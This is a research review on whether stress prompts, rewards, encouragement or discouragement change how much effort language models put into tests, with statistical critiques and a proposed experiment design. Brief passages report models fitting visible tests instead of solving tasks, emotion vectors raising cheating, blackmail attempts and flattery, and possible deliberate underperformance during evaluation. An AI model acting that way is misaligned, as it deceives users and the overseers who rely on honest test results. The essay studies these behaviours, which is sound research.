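Sun and colleagues described coverage gaps, where a test misses progress because it has no items at the right difficulty. A test that has those items can still miss progress if gains at one level cancel losses at another. Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard items. Before training, a model solves 95 easy items and 10 hard ones, and afterwards it solves 85 and 20. The total is 105 both times, so the one-parameter model would give the same ability estimate. A test with only the hard items would show the score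 doubling, and one with only the easy items would show it falling. To see both changes, a tester needs items across the range and a separate score for each level.

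## Stress, incentives and effort in language models

Testers usually receive a model that is already trained. They need to know whether pressure, rewards or a run of hard questions changes how much of its ability it uses, because one sentence in the prompt could then change its score on the same items. One much-discussed experiment reported that language models do best under moderate stress, as people do in the textbook curve. The evidence for this is weak, but later experiments provide stronger evidence that some kinds of wording change how much work a model does.

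### A hundred stressful prompts

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *StressPrompt*, wrote 100 prompts based on four psychological theories of stress. One attributes stress at work to high demands combined with little control. Twenty people rated each prompt from 1 (minimal stress) to 10 (maximal stress), and the rounded average became the prompt's stress level. The raters agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

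The researchers then used each prompt as a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. They tested seven open models from 2024 on ten benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction-following, emotional intelligence and bias. They concluded that the models did best under moderate stress on most tasks. The table gives percentage scores for two of the models. The baseline prompt only described the model as a helpful assistant.

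| Model and test | Baseline | Stress level 1 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU (knowledge) | 35.1 | 27.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 40.1 | 34.0 | 42.1 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, IFEval (following instructions) | 78.5 | 77.3 | 77.0 | 77.6 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 70.3 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, BIG-Bench Hard | 54.1 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 53.6 |
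| Phi-3-mini, IFEval | 61.5 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 60.9 |

The only large change is in the first row, where Llama-3-8B gained more than 28 points on MMLU between levels 1 and 5, then lost 3 by level 10. Its scores at the lowest levels were close to the 25% expected from guessing, and even its baseline was half that of Phi-3-mini, a smaller model. The setup probably interfered with how Llama-3-8B gave its answers, more with some prompts than with others, which would explain the change without any effect of stress.

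The falling side of the curve could easily be due to chance. At level 10, Llama-3-8B's MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 7.7 points between prompts with the same stress rating. If each level had ten prompts, chance differences between prompts would produce a gap of 3 points or more between levels more than a quarter of the time. At level 3 the standard deviation was nearly 11 points, so wording affected scores a great deal even at the same stress rating.

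A peak at a middle stress level is weak evidence by itself that moderate stress helps. If stress had no effect and each of the ten levels were equally likely to have the highest score, the peak would fall on one of the eight middle levels 80% of the time. Shen and colleagues report that harder tasks and stronger models peaked at lower stress levels, but the position of the peak on a nearly flat curve is mostly noise. They also describe the benefit of moderate stress as particularly pronounced on MMLU-Pro, but Llama-3-8B's scores there ranged only from 11.35% to 11.46% across all ten levels, and guessing gives about 10%.

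Rating the prompts for stress did not equalise their length or subject. A prompt about a demanding job may also suggest that the work matters or needs care, and a model could respond to that suggestion rather than to the stress. The researchers found that the models' deeper layers distinguish high-stress from low-stress prompts, but this doesn't show that stress affected the answers, because models represent what a text is about in any case.

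The experiment also varied the stress in the prompt, as Yerkes and Dodson varied the shock, and kept the test items the same. So even a clear inverted U would not have shown that models do best on moderately difficult items.

### Steering a model's arousal

The closest later work changes the model's internal activity instead of using stressful prompts. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for features inside Qwen3-8B that changed when they gave the same task a different emotional label. They then strengthened or weakened those features while the model worked, on scales from −10 to 10 for pleasantness, arousal and sense of control.

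Accuracy on logic, coding and mathematics was highest at an arousal setting of +3, 4.7% better than at the neutral setting. Accuracy fell towards both extremes on all three scales. But any large change to a model's internal activity may disrupt its work, whatever the change represents, and that alone would produce an inverted U.

To check whether the effect came only from disruption, Sun and colleagues steered randomly chosen features on a logic test. Accuracy varied 71% less than with the emotion features, so disruption wasn't the only cause. But random features may have little to do with the task, and a stricter control would use features that are just as active but unrelated to emotion, such as formality. The best arousal setting also moved to −3 for writing coherent stories, which makes the model's curve as hard to test as the human one.

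### Money, threats and encouragement

Offers of money seem to have little effect on how well models perform. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Some prompts offered pay for each correct answer, some asked the model to behave like a human participant, and some did both. None of these prompts changed performance significantly compared with a neutral prompt.

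With 20 runs of each task, the 23 models make 3,680 attempts under each prompt. Chance alone would change the difference between two prompts by only about one percentage point, so an average effect of 3 points or more should have been visible. A single model makes 160 attempts, too few to reliably detect even a 5-point effect. Four of the tasks had average success rates of 90% or more, which left little room for improvement. Models could use at most 2,048 tokens per answer, including their reasoning. Promised pay didn't help within that limit, but the result doesn't show whether models would have worked longer with a higher one.

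Other wording has small or inconsistent effects. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), adding angry, joyful, insecure or encouraging remarks changed accuracy by −0.1% to 2.2%, with the largest gain from encouragement written by people. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, and that the effect was hard to predict.

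Discouragement affects language models' output more reliably than encouragement or threats. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, put short statements before more than 1,300 varied tasks and had another language model grade the results. Statements that the work was meaningless or futile reduced the quality, apparent effort and length of the responses across five models. Promises, praise and threats had mixed effects. A threatened loss of money worked better than a promised gain in four of the five models.

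One explanation for the asymmetry is that models already do nearly their best on an ordinary request, so encouragement can't improve their performance much. Another is that the discouraging statements worked as instructions. The futility prompt included the words "no point in trying hard", and a model trained to follow instructions may comply.

Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate how motivated they were. Higher ratings correlated with better results (0.33 to 0.41). But some tasks were impossible, such as counting to a billion, and an impossible task could lower both the rating and the result without either affecting the other.

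Pressure can also change how a model gets its score. In *Under Pressure* (2026), a very small model (0.8 billion parameters) attempted programming tasks 20 times under each of eight emotional framings. Under pressure, it used language associated with shortcuts in 11 runs and never explicitly acknowledged its limits. Three runs showed signs of fitting the visible tests instead of solving the task. A tester who looked only at the visible tests could mistake that for better performance. The sample is tiny, and the result may not apply to larger models.

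### Does encouragement help most at middling difficulty?

*Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) comes closest to testing this. It sorted 23 tasks by each model's original accuracy into a comfort zone (above 85%), a stretch zone (60–85%) and a panic zone (below 60%), then added encouragement to the prompts. The table shows the gain in percentage points and, in brackets, in log-odds, the unit of ability in the one-parameter model.

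| Original accuracy | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 85% | 0.7 (0.32) | 2.3 (0.37) | 0 (0) |
| 60–85% | 2.5 (0.12) | 6.5 (0.33) | 5.8 (0.37) |
| Below 60% | 3.3 (0.13) | 3.3 (0.18) | 3.0 (0.16) |

In percentage points, LLaMA2 and Vicuna gained most on tasks of medium difficulty, as expected, because the success curve is steepest there. In log-odds, only Vicuna gained most on those tasks, while the other two models gained most on tasks they already did well. The log-odds figures are approximate because they come from averages over several tasks.

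Another problem is that tasks were sorted by their first result. Some landed in the lowest group partly through bad luck, and others in the highest partly through good luck, so on a second try the low group's scores tend to rise and the high group's tend to fall, even without encouragement. Measuring original accuracy twice, once for sorting and once for comparison, would avoid this. All three models are also several generations old.

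### Models work harder when asked

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when success leads to an outcome they prefer. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different groups or funding different policies. They used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and these rankings predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy on average.

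Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the outcome.

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version | Model-task pairs with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|
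| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Direct appeal for a strong effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference, although the models could clearly write better texts. In another comparison, the writing was worse with a harmful cause than with no cause, and judges preferred the harmful version only 40.5% of the time. The researchers had removed outright refusals, so the remaining texts were apparently lower-quality attempts.

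The appeal for effort probably improved the writing by less than the 76.8% figure suggests, because it also made the texts longer, by about 66 words for incident reports, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. But it improved other features too, such as the fluency of translations. A plain request for careful work is therefore a more promising way for testers to elicit capability than an imaginary reward.

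### Measuring unused ability

A low score can't by itself show that a model held back, because the task may have been beyond it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by testing the component skills separately. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities towards a given goal, and measure it as

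GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result on the whole task, R₀ is the result of random choices, and R* is the result it would get by fully using its component skills. A score of 1 means the model fully uses those skills, and 0 means it does no better than random.

In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. For an 8-centimetre block, that is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2 centimetres.

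To find R*, the researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then ran a simulation that added errors of that size to the real heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. If random pairs average 15 centimetres, the simulated pairs average 17.3 and the model's towers average 16.8, the model's goal-directedness is (16.8 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or about 0.78. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurement errors allow.

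Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. On tasks that required measuring, none clearly reached it, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took far fewer measurements when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before carrying on. Conversation length did not explain the drop.

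Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, but they still fell well short of what its skills allowed. Telling it that the answer didn't matter made the towers worse. The models ranked in a similar order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, at least on tasks involving blocks.

The method assumes that models use their skills fully in the short tests. If a model also holds back in those tests, R* is too low and the model's goal-directedness looks too high. The researchers also left out runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps. These came mostly from smaller models and might have shown something about persistence. The researchers could not test reasoning models systematically because those models often invented the environment's replies. They also acknowledge that a model may take fewer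 measurements because developers trained it to give short answers and finish promptly.

#### What counts as trying?

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They keep "tried" in quotation marks and aim to define it precisely for machine-learning models.

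Such a definition needs a sign of trying that is independent of success. If a tester counted a model as trying only when it succeeded, every failure would count as a lack of trying, and no test could rule out a capability. Everitt and colleagues' measurements provide an independent sign. If a model measures a block many times in one setting and once in another, although the goal in both is an accurate height, it has left an ability unused. A tester can establish this without deciding whether the model cared about the tower.

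Behavioural tests may not always be enough to evaluate a model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a model may behave well, or underperform during a test, because doing so serves some other objective. It therefore combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal representations.

### Hard tasks and tedious ones

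Recent models have consistent preferences among tasks. *Task Preferences*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists difficulty among the strongest predictors of which tasks Anthropic's models choose. Mythos Preview tended to prefer harder tasks, and its preferences correlated with difficulty more strongly than those of the other models tested, at roughly 0.4 to 0.6. But *Model Welfare Assessment*, from the same notes, mentions several cases in which Mythos Preview gave up on a task and said it was too difficult.

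Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task and then carry out the version they chose. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. The gap was wider in more capable models.

The tedious tasks were also easy ones. If a dislike of tedium lowered accuracy, a strong model might do worse than expected on a long run of easy items, and its success could seem to peak at medium difficulty. However, Wang and colleagues measured models' choices, not whether they did the tedious work badly, and Zhou and Ackerman's null result is a reason not to assume that they would. But *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in an agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation.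 Preferences may affect how long a model keeps working without affecting the quality of a single piece of writing.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Researchers at Anthropic have found internal states that could connect an emotional prompt to a change in behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting direction in the model's activity is called an emotion vector.

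The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. When the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, from safe to dangerous, activity along the vectors changed.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers had the model choose between pairs from a set of 64 activities, and added an emotion vector to its internal activations while it processed half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. That would raise a 50% chance of being chosen to about 77%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 15%. Emotion vectors also affected how often the model cheated on tasks, attempted blackmail or flattered users.

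Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions, meaning behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and produced by internal representations of emotion concepts. They state that functional emotions don't imply subjective experience. They found no sign of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity from one token to the next, although the model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation. These experiments show that emotion concepts can change a model's choices and conduct, but not that accuracy peaks at a moderate level of any emotion.

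### Does effort need feeling?

People who disagree about whether language models have a human stress curve often disagree about what produces it. Some think the curve requires felt motivation, because a bored person's attention wanders and a frightened person panics, while a system that feels nothing has no reason to do either. This is a good reason not to assume that human findings carry over to models, but it doesn't rule out an effect. Discouraging prompts do reduce the quality of models' work, and the learning peak during training shows that an inverted U can arise from arithmetic alone.

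A second view is that a functional state is enough if it affects effort. Defenders of this view can cite the emotion vectors, which change behaviour when researchers alter them directly. But the defenders still have to show that ordinary test conditions make such states strong enough to change a score.

Models might also imitate people. Their training data contain many stories of people who perform well or badly under pressure, and textbooks that present the stress curve as a law. A model that plays a stressed character might therefore make the mistakes such a character would make. This fits the idea of functional states, because Sofroniew and colleagues think that models learn emotion concepts from human writing. But in Belotti and colleagues' experiment, asking models to behave like human participants didn't change their results, as it should have if imitation were simple and strong.

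Nahum and colleagues study only what models report and do, and make no claim about internal states or consciousness. This behavioural approach is the most useful one for a tester, who needs to know whether a sentence about high stakes changes the score. Its weakness is that it gives little guidance about new situations. For example, a clearer instruction should remove the effect if the model is following an implied instruction, but may not if the effect comes from an internal state that builds up over a long task.

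This evidence doesn't show whether a model feels anything. An unfelt state that steers effort, a skilled imitation and a felt emotion could all produce the same scores. Unchanged scores would not rule out feeling either, since a person can be miserable and still get every answer right. Models' own reports don't settle the question, because models learned from human writing how people describe motivation. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* calls it debatable whether such computations in a language model can teach us about those in biological brains.

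### An experiment on the practical question

A better experiment would present the same target items under different, randomly assigned conditions. This could establish whether pressure or the difficulty of the surrounding items changes how well a model uses its ability.

Testers would first estimate the model's success curve from a separate set of items with neutral prompts, using item difficulties that weren't estimated from that model's own results. They would then choose 500 target items ranging from easy to hard for the model. Before each target item, the model would answer five other items that were easy (about 90% success), matched to its ability (50%) or very hard (10%). These five items would come from other subjects so that their answers didn't help with the target. The prompt would describe the stakes as low, moderate or high.

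Three kinds of surrounding items and three levels of stakes make nine combinations. If the model attempted each target item three times in each combination, it would make 13,500 attempts, 4,500 at each level of stakes. That is enough to detect a difference of 3 percentage points between two levels about 80% of the time.

Testers should choose the wording of prompts as carefully as the number of attempts. They should write at least ten versions for each level of stakes, matched for length and for how clearly they ask for careful work. Suppose scores vary across wordings with a standard deviation of about 2 points. With one version per level, the difference between two levels would have a standard error of nearly 3 points from wording alone, however many items the model attempted. Ten versions per level would reduce that to 0.9 points.

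Testers should give every target item the same token budget, large enough that the model rarely reaches it under neutral conditions. They would record how many tokens the model used on each target item, to detect changes in effort even when success stays the same. Very hard surrounding items would also make the conversation longer, so testers should pad conversations with easier items to the same length.

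Refusals and early stops need separate counts. For example, 100 attempts under neutral conditions might give 60 correct answers, 30 wrong answers and 10 early stops, while 100 attempts under high stakes might give 55 correct answers, 20 wrong answers and 25 early stops.

| Condition | Correct, of all attempts | Correct, of finished attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 67% |
| High stakes | 55% | 73% |

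A tester who left out unfinished attempts would conclude that high stakes helped, even though the model solved fewer items. The model may have stopped working on the items it was most likely to get wrong, which would raise its accuracy on the rest. Reporting the numbers of correct, incorrect and unfinished attempts shows the drop in solved items.

The last step is to compare success on the target items with the success curve. If high stakes raise the log-odds of success by the same amount at every difficulty, they work like any other improvement in elicitation. If they help on easy items and hurt on hard ones, the result resembles the original finding in mice. If moderate challenge helps, success on the same target items should be higher after matched surroundings than after easy or very hard ones. Testers should state that prediction before they begin and repeat the experiment on several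 current models, because an effect in one model could come from a quirk of its training.
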